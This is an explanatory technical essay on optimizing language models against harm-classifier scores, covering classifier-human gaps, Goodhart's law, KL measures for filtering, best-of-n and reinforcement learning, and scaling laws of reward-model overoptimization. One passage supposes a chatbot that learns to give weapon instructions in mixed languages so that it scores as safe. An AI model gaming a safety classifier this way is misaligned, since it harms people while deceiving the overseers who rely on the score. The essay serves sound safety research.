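# Optimizing language models against harm-classifier scores: how strength of optimization affects real harm

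## Harm classifiers, human judgement and the gap between them

A harm classifier is a model that reads a prompt and a language model's response, and judges whether the response is harmful. Chatbot developers rely on these classifiers, also known as guard models, because human verdicts cost too much to collect on every output. The classifier's verdict is usually a score, which is sometimes wrong. If developers only use the scores to audit outputs, the errors do limited damage because they occur about as often as they did in testing. But if developers use the scores to choose between outputs or train the language model, a harmful output wrongly scored as safe is favoured as much as one that is safe. The score may then keep improving after the harm that people would recognise has stopped falling. How soon this happens depends on the method and on how strongly the developer optimizes against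 the score.

### What goes in and what comes out

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier of this kind that Meta released for anyone to download. Its input is a single text with four parts: a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what is safe and unsafe under each; an instruction to assess either the user's message or the assistant's; the conversation; and the format for the answer. The classifier answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the answer is "unsafe", lists the violated categories on a second line. Meta's in-house red team, whose job is to provoke models into bad behaviour, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses by hand, and three quarters of these served as training data.

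A harm classifier's result depends heavily on whether it assesses the user's prompt or the model's response. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models about 6,000 prompts and compared the label on each prompt with a label on each response. The labels matched in only 50.46% of pairs. In most mismatches, the prompt was labelled malicious but the model responded safely. A classifier's label on the prompt alone is therefore weak evidence of harm in the output.

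The score comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to every candidate word before writing one. *TWGuard* (2026) describes how to turn the probability of a guard model's first word into a continuous safety score, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the output is to be safe. If the classifier assigns 0.92 to "safe" and 0.08 to "unsafe", the safety score is 0.92. Some classifiers score harm instead. Perspective API, which the company Jigsaw built to rate online comments, returns a toxicity score, and one minus that number serves as the safety score.

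The developer sets a threshold, the safety score at or above which an output counts as acceptable. Our example score of 0.92 passes at a threshold of 0.9 and fails at 0.95. Raising the threshold blocks more harmful outputs and more harmless ones, but it may have little effect if the scores are clustered. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that reasons before it answers were at zero or one. When limited to flagging 1% of harmless items, the model kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches.

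This kind of score measures how certain the classifier is, not how severe the harm is. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a text with a toxicity score of 0.7 is not necessarily more toxic than one with a score of 0.5, because the higher score only means the classifier is more confident. That confidence can also be unreliable. If a classifier is well calibrated, about nine in ten outputs with a safety score of 0.9 are safe. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that the confidence of Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate guard models in its comparison, was less reliable than their accuracy would suggest. It also counts the errors that a model makes with more than 90% confidence. These are the worst errors for anyone optimizing against a score, because a search for the highest score favors them and a stricter threshold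 may not screen them out.

### The human verdict

Welbl and colleagues argue that human judgement has to define the benefit of making language models less toxic, because what matters in the end is how the models affect people. Human-judged harm is therefore the share of outputs that trained human raters call harmful under a stated definition.

Raters disagree, and carelessness is only part of the reason. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a chatbot that replied cheerfully to a user who proposed looking for "the lynching tree". Of 104 raters, 61 called the exchange unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters, though each group had only about two dozen members. Other disagreements come from unclear instructions. The raters in the study by Welbl and colleagues had no clear rule for sarcasm, for toxic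 text quoted in order to reject it, or for rudeness towards Nazis. Better instructions would settle some of these disagreements, but *DICES Dataset* (2023), which documents a collection of safety ratings from diverse raters, says that separating sincere differences of belief from rater error still needs work.

Human raters are also likely to disagree most where it matters most, on the cases that classifiers get wrong. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports human ratings of borderline prompts, drawn from cases that a strong guard model had got wrong. The raters agreed with a kappa of 0.55 (kappa corrects for chance; 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect agreement). Pairs of raters in the audit by Mishra and colleagues, which did not target a classifier's errors, reached 0.66. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it seems reasonable to expect that outputs which confuse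 a classifier will often divide people too.

To save money, many researchers replace human raters with a second model that judges what counts as truly harmful, but these models also disagree with one another. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the widely used guard models Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma agreed with one another at kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two of the language models used as annotators gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples from one popular dataset. A result that relies on a second model as judge therefore describes how two models relate, and a separate check is needed to establish how well it reflects human judgement.

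### Ways of using the score

All the methods start from a base policy, the language model's output distribution before any optimization against the score. They differ in where they use the score.

Developers can apply a harm classifier before the language model exists, by filtering its training data. They score each document and remove the ones that look harmful. Welbl and colleagues did this to a large web corpus with Perspective API. As they lowered the maximum permitted toxicity score from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05, the share of documents left fell from 85% to 57% to 22%.

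When a classifier is used to filter outputs, the language model writes a response, the classifier scores it, and the user sees either the response or a refusal. Filtering does not change the model itself.

Rejection sampling keeps drawing outputs until one passes the threshold. The number of draws it needs depends on the acceptance rate, which is the share of base-policy samples that pass. At an acceptance rate of 5%, it needs twenty draws on average. Welbl and colleagues capped the number at four and, if none passed, returned the one the classifier scored as least toxic.

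That fallback is best-of-n with a small n: the system draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Some papers call best-of-n "rejection sampling", but rejection sampling accepts any output that scores above a threshold. Best-of-n returns only the highest-scoring output, and its score tends to be more extreme when n is larger.

In reinforcement learning, the classifier's score serves as the reward. The language model writes responses, the classifier scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. After many rounds, the model may often produce outputs that the base policy would almost never have produced. Researchers commonly use KL divergence, measured in nats, to express how far the optimized output distribution has moved from the base policy.

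### The classifier-human gap

When people and the classifier rate the same set of outputs, the classifier-human gap is the human-judged harm rate minus the classifier-judged harm rate. A positive gap means hidden harm, with people rating more outputs harmful than the classifier does, and a negative gap means over-flagging.

Two kinds of error underlie the two rates. A false accept is a harmful output that the classifier passes as safe, and a false alarm is a harmless output that it flags as harmful. Here is an invented case with 1,000 outputs.

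| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: flagged | 30 | 20 (false alarms) | 50 |
| Classifier: passed | 20 (false accepts) | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The gap between the human and classifier harm rates equals false accepts (harmful outputs the classifier misses) minus false alarms, divided by the number of outputs, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If people and the classifier each label 50 outputs harmful but agree on only 30 of them, the gap is zero, even though the classifier has missed 20 of the 50 harmful outputs and flagged 20 harmless ones.

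False accepts and false rejects stop cancelling once a developer acts on the classifier's verdicts. Suppose the system shows users only the 950 outputs that passed. The classifier-judged harm rate among these is zero because the classifier passed them all, but people find 20 harmful ones, a gap of +2.1 percentage points. The gap on accepted outputs can never be negative. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, call these remaining false accepts contamination. They distinguish it from amplification, in which a later selection step picks the contaminated outputs more often than their share of the accepted outputs.

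The gap can also change sign without any change in the classifier. If the error rates stay as in the table, with 40% of harmful outputs missed and 2.1% of harmless ones flagged, but the language model improves until only 10 outputs in 1,000 are harmful, the classifier makes about 4 false accepts and 21 false alarms, for a gap of −1.7 points. With 200 harmful outputs in 1,000, the gap is roughly +6 points. A similar drop in harmful outputs probably contributed to a finding by Welbl and colleagues that, after strong measures against toxicity, most of the outputs Perspective API still scored as toxic were false positives according to human raters.

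Real classifiers both flag harmless responses and miss harmful ones. Mishra and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's model, without further training on 6,998 prompt-response pairs, of which a stand-in judge rated 3.56% harmful. The precision and recall they report imply that the classifier flagged about 640 responses, compared with about 250 that the judge rated harmful, a gap of −5.6 points. The classifier missed more than half of those harmful responses, even though the gap alone would make it look overcautious. Part of the mismatch arises because Llama Guard was trained on a different definition of harm from the one the judge applied.

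For this reason, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) recommends reporting the two error rates separately. Its comparison of general-purpose language models as moderators shows how much the two rates can differ. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

Rater disagreement limits how precisely we can measure the gap. Mishra and colleagues had people check 1,050 pairs. One annotator marked 161 responses harmful, the other marked 103, and the stand-in judge marked 163. If we treat the judge as the classifier, the gap is −0.2 percentage points using the first annotator's labels and −5.7 using the second's. A shift of two or three points under optimization therefore means little unless the same raters, with the same instructions, produced both measurements.

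### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general reason to expect trouble when a model is optimized against a harm classifier. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later; *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. In machine learning, the score being optimized is called the proxy score, and what is taken as the truth it stands for is called the gold score. For harm classifiers, the proxy is the safety score, and the gold score is human judgement or, failing that, a stand-in judge. Overoptimization means that the proxy score still improves while the gold score stalls or falls.

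*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several mechanisms behind the law, two of which matter most for harm classifiers.

The regressional form is selection on noise. Imagine that a user asks a chatbot about the safe dose of a painkiller, and that the system draws fifty answers and keeps the one with the highest safety score. Some answers are safer than others. But the score also moves with turns of phrase that have nothing to do with harm, and the winner will tend to be an answer whose wording happened to score well. On average it is less safe than its score indicates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the shortfall for a simple case. Let the proxy be the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then

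expected gold score = proxy score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise has a third of the variance of true safety, three quarters of any gain in the score is a gain in true safety. Under this mechanism alone, stronger optimization still improves safety, but by less than the score increases. A score confined between 0 and 1 cannot be exactly normal, so the formula fits an unbounded rescaling of it better.

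The extremal form is worse because optimization carries the outputs out of the region where the classifier was trained, and the old relation between score and harm no longer holds there. All of Llama Guard's fine-tuning data was in English, and Inan and colleagues do not guarantee its performance in other languages. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot with one reward for helpfulness and another for the safety score, on prompts that include requests for weapon instructions. Refusing earns only the safety reward, but giving the instructions in a mixture of languages might earn both if the classifier was not trained on anything like it. As training rewards such answers more often, the chatbot writes more of them, and harm rises together with the safety score. Gao and colleagues suspect that this mechanism contributed to the eventual decline in gold scores they observed with reward models, which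 score general quality instead of harm.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply. A developer can estimate the regressional shortfall by having people rate a sample of ordinary outputs, but that sample will contain few or no examples from the region where the extremal failure occurs. The severity of that failure depends on the largest errors, not the average one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether optimizing too much is merely useless or actually harmful.

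So a developer with a given classifier has to decide which optimization method to use and how strongly to optimize, and needs a way to tell when optimization has gone too far. The developer can't tell this from the safety score, because the score keeps rising during overoptimization.

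## Putting filtering, best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one scale

A developer controls the strength of a filter through its threshold, of best-of-n through the number of draws, and of reinforcement learning mostly through the length of training. There is no direct way to compare a threshold of 0.9 with sixteen draws or two thousand training steps. Researchers therefore convert all three into KL divergence, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats as the measure of how much optimization a method has done. If p(y) is the probability of an output y under the base policy and q(y) is its probability after optimization, then

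KL = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. To read the formula, take an output from the optimized system, work out how many times likelier it has become, take the natural logarithm, and average over many outputs. If everything the system now writes has become ten times likelier, the KL is ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

### Filters and rejection sampling

Suppose that a share a of base-policy samples passes the threshold. Rejection sampling never returns the rest, so the passing outputs divide all the probability among themselves. They keep their relative frequencies, because the sampler takes whichever passing output comes first. The probability of each one therefore rises from p(y) to p(y)/a. The logarithm of the ratio is the same for every output the sampler can return, and so is the average:

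KL = ln(1/a).

If a classifier passes two thirds of samples, resampling until one passes gives a KL divergence of about 0.4 nats from the original model, and each halving of the acceptance rate adds another 0.69. A plain filter, which blocks rejected responses without resampling, gives the same distribution among the responses that users see.

The acceptance rate usually varies from prompt to prompt, so the overall rate can be misleading. Suppose every response passes for half of the prompts, but only 1% pass for the other half. The overall acceptance rate is 50.5%, which would correspond to a KL of 0.68 nats. But the KL is actually zero for the first half and 4.6 nats for the second, so the average over prompts is 2.3 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to estimate the KL from only the number of draws needed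 to get a response that passes. Each prompt is scored zero if the first draw passes, or 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 if the fifth is the first to pass, with other counts following the same pattern. The average of these scores is an unbiased estimate of the KL.

Filtering the training data fits roughly on the same scale. Welbl and colleagues point out that if a language model matched its training data exactly, filtering its outputs and training a new model on what remained would be equivalent to filtering the data. Under that assumption, their three data filters, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of documents, would correspond to 0.16, 0.56 and 1.5 nats per document. Real training is less exact and can amplify biases in the data.

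### Best-of-n

For best-of-n, it helps to replace each output's score with its rank. Let u be the share of base-policy samples that score lower than the output. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples falls below a given u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at that rank. The average of ln u under it is −1/n, and the average logarithm of the factor is therefore

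KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Accepting only the top 1/n of outputs would give a KL divergence of ln n nats from the original model. The divergence for best-of-n is up to one nat smaller because the output it selects can fall outside the top 1/n, and does so about 37% of the time when n is large.

| Method | Setting | KL (nats) | Draws per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 67% accepted | 0.40 | 1.5 on average |
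| Best-of-n | n = 4 | 0.64 | 4 |
| Best-of-n | n = 16 | 1.84 | 16 |
| Rejection sampling | 10% accepted | 2.3 | 10 on average |
| Best-of-n | n = 256 | 4.55 | 256 |
| Rejection sampling | 1% accepted | 4.6 | 100 on average |
| Best-of-n | n = 60,000 | about 10 | 60,000 |

The last row shows why nobody uses best-of-n for heavy optimization. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically train with reinforcement learning to around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach 10 nats.

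Beirami and colleagues prove that the best-of-n formula is only an upper bound on the KL, though many papers report it as exact. The derivation above assumes that the n draws are all different, which fails when the base policy produces the same output repeatedly. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the better output's probability, by returning it every time, so the KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 4.55 nats at n = 256 and keeps growing with n.

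Chatbots come close to this case when they answer a dangerous request with a stock refusal. If a particular refusal makes up 30% of the base policy's responses and gets the highest safety score, the KL levels off at ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. The formula is accurate for long, varied responses. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no single output has a base probability above δ. That is about 0.0005 nats when n = 16 and δ is one in a million. They also found that the formula overstates the KL at around twenty draws for a short factual prompt such as "What is the capital of France?"

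A developer can check for the problem by looking up the base probability ε of the output that won. The average of

ln( (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε )

is also an upper bound on the KL, and it stops growing once n is much larger than 1/ε. It overshoots by up to a nat when ε is tiny. Beirami and colleagues offer a refined version that removes the overshoot and followed the exact value closely in their examples. They conjecture that it too is an upper bound on average, on the strength of tens of thousands of random numerical trials, but have no proof.

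Tied scores lower the KL as well, and harm classifiers produce many ties. As noted in the previous section, almost all the scores from one reasoning guard model were zero or one. With a two-valued score and ties broken at random, best-of-n is rejection sampling with a limit on the number of draws, and its KL cannot exceed ln(1/a), where a is the fraction of outputs with the top score. If that fraction is 90%, the KL is about 0.11 nats whether the system draws ten samples or ten thousand.

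### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no such formula for the KL divergence, because the final distribution depends on everything that happened in training. Summing over all possible outputs is infeasible, so researchers estimate the divergence from responses sampled from the trained model. For each response, they add up the log probabilities of its tokens (the words or word fragments a model writes one at a time) under the trained model and subtract the same total under the base policy. They then average the differences over many responses.

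The estimate is correct on average but can be noisy. It can also be negative, which the true KL never is, because some responses are less likely under the trained model than under the base policy. A popular fix, from John Schulman, adds p(y)/q(y) − 1 to each difference. The added term averages zero and keeps the value for each response from going negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tested both estimators on a small GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier choosing the preferred examples. The plain average gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while Schulman's version gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54.

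The trouble came from negative reviews, which were likely under the original model but which the tuned model almost never wrote. When it did write one, p(y)/q(y) was enormous. A model trained against a harm classifier should have the same problem with harmful outputs. Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token at each position, instead of only the token that the model wrote. Its estimates are never negative, and in their test their standard deviation was 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the plain average.

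Developers often add a KL penalty during training to keep the model near the base policy, but they still need to measure the KL afterward, because the penalty is weak evidence that the model stayed close. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the plain log-ratio estimate of KL works as intended if the developer subtracts it from the reward. If the developer instead puts it directly into the training loss, its gradient is zero on average, so it does not systematically pull the model back toward the base policy.

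Gao and colleagues report that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Each step starts from the previous step's policy, whereas best-of-n draws from the base policy however large n is.

### How far a method can multiply an output's probability

KL is an average, so it can stay modest even when a few outputs become far more common. If false accepts are the concern, it helps to know the largest factor by which a method can multiply the probability of any one output.

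Rejection sampling multiplies the probability of every passing output by 1/a, where a is the share of the base model's outputs that pass. Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n, because it can only return one of its n draws, and the chance that those draws include a particular output is at most n times its base probability. These limits equal the draws per output in the table. The sampler Welbl and colleagues used stopped after four draws, so it could at most quadruple the probability of any output. Reinforcement learning has no fixed limit, because training can in principle raise the probability of any output the base policy could produce to one.

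Suppose a harmful output gets a perfect safety score and the base policy produces it once in a million samples. Best-of-100 or a filter that accepts 1% of samples raises its probability to at most one in ten thousand. A trained policy could produce it every time, with a KL divergence from the base policy of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats.

The contrast remains when the KL is equal. Best-of-100 has a KL of 3.6 nats. At the same KL, a trained policy could produce the harmful output in about 31% of its responses, if the relative frequencies of all other outputs stayed the same. Even at 1.1 nats, about the KL of best-of-7, it could do so in one response in ten.

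Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model samples, so a training run might never find an output that the base policy produces one time in a million. But if related outputs also score well, rewarding them may make the rare output likely enough to be sampled, and training can then reinforce it directly.

The same limits apply to a whole class of outputs, so before deploying a sampler, a developer can calculate a ceiling on the share of harmful outputs that the classifier misses. In the previous section's invented example, the classifier passed 950 of 1,000 outputs, and 20 of those were harmful. Filtering raises the share of these false accepts from 2% to 2% / 0.95, or 2.1%. Best-of-16 has a ceiling of 32%, and the true share would be about 28% if the false accepts outscored everything else. This increase is possible even though best-of-16 diverges from the base model by less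 than two nats. The ceiling is reliable only if the developer has estimated the base rate, here 2%, accurately.

### Why the loss can barely move

Some developers check for side effects by measuring the language model's loss, which is the average negative log probability it assigns to each token of real text. Welbl and colleagues show that filtering can distort a model badly without raising its loss much.

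They consider a rejection sampler that accepts every text the classifier passes and lets a flagged text through with some small probability ε. (With ε at zero, the sampler could run forever on a prompt whose every continuation fails.) This ε is the minimum acceptance rate for any text, a much smaller number than a, the share of all samples that pass. After filtering, the probability of any text is at least ε times what it was. Taking logarithms and dividing by the length of the document, L tokens, gives

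increase in loss per token ≤ −(1/L) ln ε.

The sampler incurs the penalty once per document, so the penalty per token is smaller in longer documents. At an ε of one in a hundred million, the total penalty is 18.4 nats, or 0.037 nats per token for a 500-token document. The base model in the study had a loss of 2.40, so this is an increase of about 1.5%.

The bound holds however bad the classifier is. Welbl and colleagues give the example of one that flags every text mentioning female actors. A sampler using it would almost stop writing about them, yet the loss on 500-token texts about them would rise by no more than 0.037 per token. The KL divergence would also be small. If such texts made up 5% of the base policy's output, removing all of them would give a KL divergence of ln(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats.

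Their measurements with a real toxicity classifier are consistent with this. On texts about actors and several American ethnic groups, a filter that flagged anything with a toxicity score above 0.05 raised the loss by at most 0.02 to 0.05 per token, depending on the group. Best-of-4 raised it by at most 0.09 to 0.13. Gaps this small and this similar across groups can't rule out bias, as the argument about the female actors shows. Welbl and colleagues recommend treating a large gap as a possible sign of bias, but not taking a small gap as evidence that bias is absent.

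### Equal KL, unequal pressure

Within any one method, KL divergence from the base policy is a good measure of optimization strength. Gao and colleagues fit their curves of true quality against it because it produces clean trends. But they advise against using it to compare methods, because a model can move far from the base policy without scoring any better, and even a small move can change the model in important ways.

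A policy's KL divergence from the base policy can be large without any reduction in harm, or small despite a large increase in harm. Suppose the base policy opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and training makes it do so every time. The KL is 4.6 nats, the same as for a filter that rejects 99 samples in 100, but the answers may be no safer. Now suppose training instead raises the share of harmful answers from 0.1% to 2% and leaves the model otherwise unchanged. Harm increases twentyfold, but the KL is 0.04 nats, well below the 0.19 nats of best-of-2.

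Reinforcement learning makes a lot of changes that add KL but have little effect on harm, such as starting answers with "Certainly". Gao and colleagues found that it needed far more KL than best-of-n both to improve true quality and to overoptimize. KL also depends on response length because it adds up over tokens. A shift of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a 500-token answer and 0.4 over a 20-token one, so KL figures are hard to compare between studies with different response lengths.

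Even the two sampling methods differ at equal KL. Beirami and colleagues calculate how often an optimized output outscores a fresh sample from the base policy. Best-of-4 does so up to 80% of the time, at a KL of 0.64 nats. Rejection sampling with the same KL accepts 53% of samples and outscores the base policy about 74% of the time. At equal compute, rejection sampling does better. With an average of four draws per output, it outscores the base policy 87.5% of the time, though its KL is then 1.39 nats.

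A cap on KL also doesn't guarantee that a higher reward means a more useful model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when reward errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, some policies can reach arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. A safety score between 0 and 1 can't have errors of this kind, since no error can exceed 1. But developers sometimes use a classifier's raw output as the reward, before it is converted to that range, as Amini and colleagues did with their sentiment classifier. The raw output has no upper limit, so the theorem may be relevant there.

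Gao and colleagues suggest the gain in proxy score as an alternative measure of optimization, since every method is designed to raise that score directly. Measured this way, best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike. A developer can compare how much true safety each method yields for the same rise in the classifier's score, and changes to the model that don't affect the score no longer count as optimization.

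The gain in a harm classifier's safety score understates further optimization when the score is already near 1, because it cannot go above 1. Moving from 0.98 to 0.999 adds only 0.019 to the score, but raises the classifier's odds that the output is safe from 49:1 to 999:1. The logarithm of those odds, which rises from 3.9 to 6.9, is a better axis. Two classifiers may also give very different scores to the same outputs, so a gain on one doesn't translate into a gain on another. Unlike the limits of 1/a and n, the gain in score does not limit how common a particular false accept could become.

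## How reward-model scores and true quality part under optimization

Finding the point where optimization stops helping requires comparing the score with what it is meant to measure at many strengths of optimization. Researchers have done this mostly with reward models, which are trained on people's choices between pairs of responses and score general quality. Much of what developers expect from harm classifiers under optimization is based on analogy with these results.

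OpenAI compared reward-model scores with human judgements in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The researchers trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then used reinforcement learning to train policies against it with different amounts of optimization. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization produced summaries that the labellers liked better, as the reward model predicted. With more optimization, their approval levelled off and then fell, while the reward model kept predicting improvement.

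Fitting a formula to curves like this requires many points, and each point requires many human comparisons because differences in preference are often small.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human labelling by using a large reward model, which they called the gold model, to label the data. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. A policy of 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers always labelled the response with the higher gold-model score as the better one. The labels therefore had none of the noise that human labels have. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which the researchers kept a tenth for testing.

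They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized the policy against each one, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Because the gold model could score every output, they could track the true score however far they optimized.

One of the study's prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten draws, the answer that scored highest on a small proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred draws, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 draws, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score was back up to 0.55. Gold scores for single prompts fluctuate like this, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

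### Where the gold score peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and let R be the average gain in gold score over the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The square root suits best-of-n because, when scores are normally distributed, the best of n draws beats the average by roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so the score rises roughly linearly with d. In both formulas, α measures the gain in true quality from optimization and β measures the loss that offsets it. Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients with the two forms of Goodhart's law described in the opening section. The proxy score rises faster than α alone would predict, which they interpret as selection on noise. They attribute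 β mostly to the proxy failing on outputs unlike its training data.

R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the KL is α²/(4β²) and the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. The KL at the peak is then exp(2α/β − 2), and the gain is β exp(α/β − 1).

Take α = 1 and β = 0.3, which are invented values for illustration. Best-of-n peaks at 2.8 nats, or about 43 draws.

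| Draws (n) | KL (nats) | Gain in gold score (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.16 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so ten draws give 92% of the gain from 43. The gain falls to zero at a KL of 11.1 nats, four times the KL at the peak, and beyond that the selected outputs are worse than ordinary ones.

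With the same coefficients, reinforcement learning would peak at 106 nats. Its coefficients come from a separate fit, though, so this later peak doesn't make it the safer method. The formula does make its peak much harder to locate. If β is 0.33 instead of 0.3, the best-of-n peak moves from 2.8 to 2.3 nats, while the reinforcement learning peak moves from 106 to 58. A developer who trained to 106 nats in that case would go to almost twice the KL of the true peak, but would lose only about 6% of the gain because the curve is so flat there.

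The evidence that the formulas hold outside the range of the data is stronger for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and only then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), where the formula still predicted the gold score well. For reinforcement learning, they predicted the later part of each curve from the earlier part, but they had already seen the whole curve when they chose the formula. The reinforcement-learning formula also can't be right for very light optimization, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, the only one of the two scores that a developer sees in practice.

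### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimize. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy and only β changed, falling as the proxies grew. These trends are regular enough that researchers can predict the peak for a large proxy from experiments on small ones.

More training data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much new data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, but found only weak support for this.

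Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence that a much stronger language model wouldn't exploit a proxy faster.

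A KL penalty did not improve true quality in these experiments. At any given KL, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but the same gold scores. The penalty only made the policy settle at a lower KL, which a developer could also achieve by stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training algorithm's settings.

When they compared the two methods at equal proxy score, reinforcement learning initially had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so it needed a bigger rise in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n. It later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n.

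Developers can also collect new labels during training and retrain the proxy on them. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they worked out what their formula implies. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each stage, and that α and β stay the same throughout. Each stage then gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and adding up the k stages gives

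R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k to the gain. It repairs only the damage that β represents, so the loss from selection on noise remains. Assuming constant coefficients is a strong assumption. Under it, four stages that each went as far as the original peak would quadruple the original gain, which would require that the policy never run short of things to improve. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the stages become too short.

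### Training on preferences without a reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself on pairs of responses. Training aims to make the preferred response in each pair more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the base policy. Since there is no separate score to exploit, one might hope that DPO would avoid overoptimization.

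In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. They ran each combination with seven settings of the coefficient that keeps the model near the base policy, and GPT-4 judged how often the resulting summaries beat those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the base policy grew, this win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. When the coefficient constrained the model only loosely, the best results often came after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

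Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as Gao's formula. Gao and colleagues use this quadratic form for best-of-n. Results like these support the idea that win rates rise and then fall as d increases, but they can't show which formula describes the curve.

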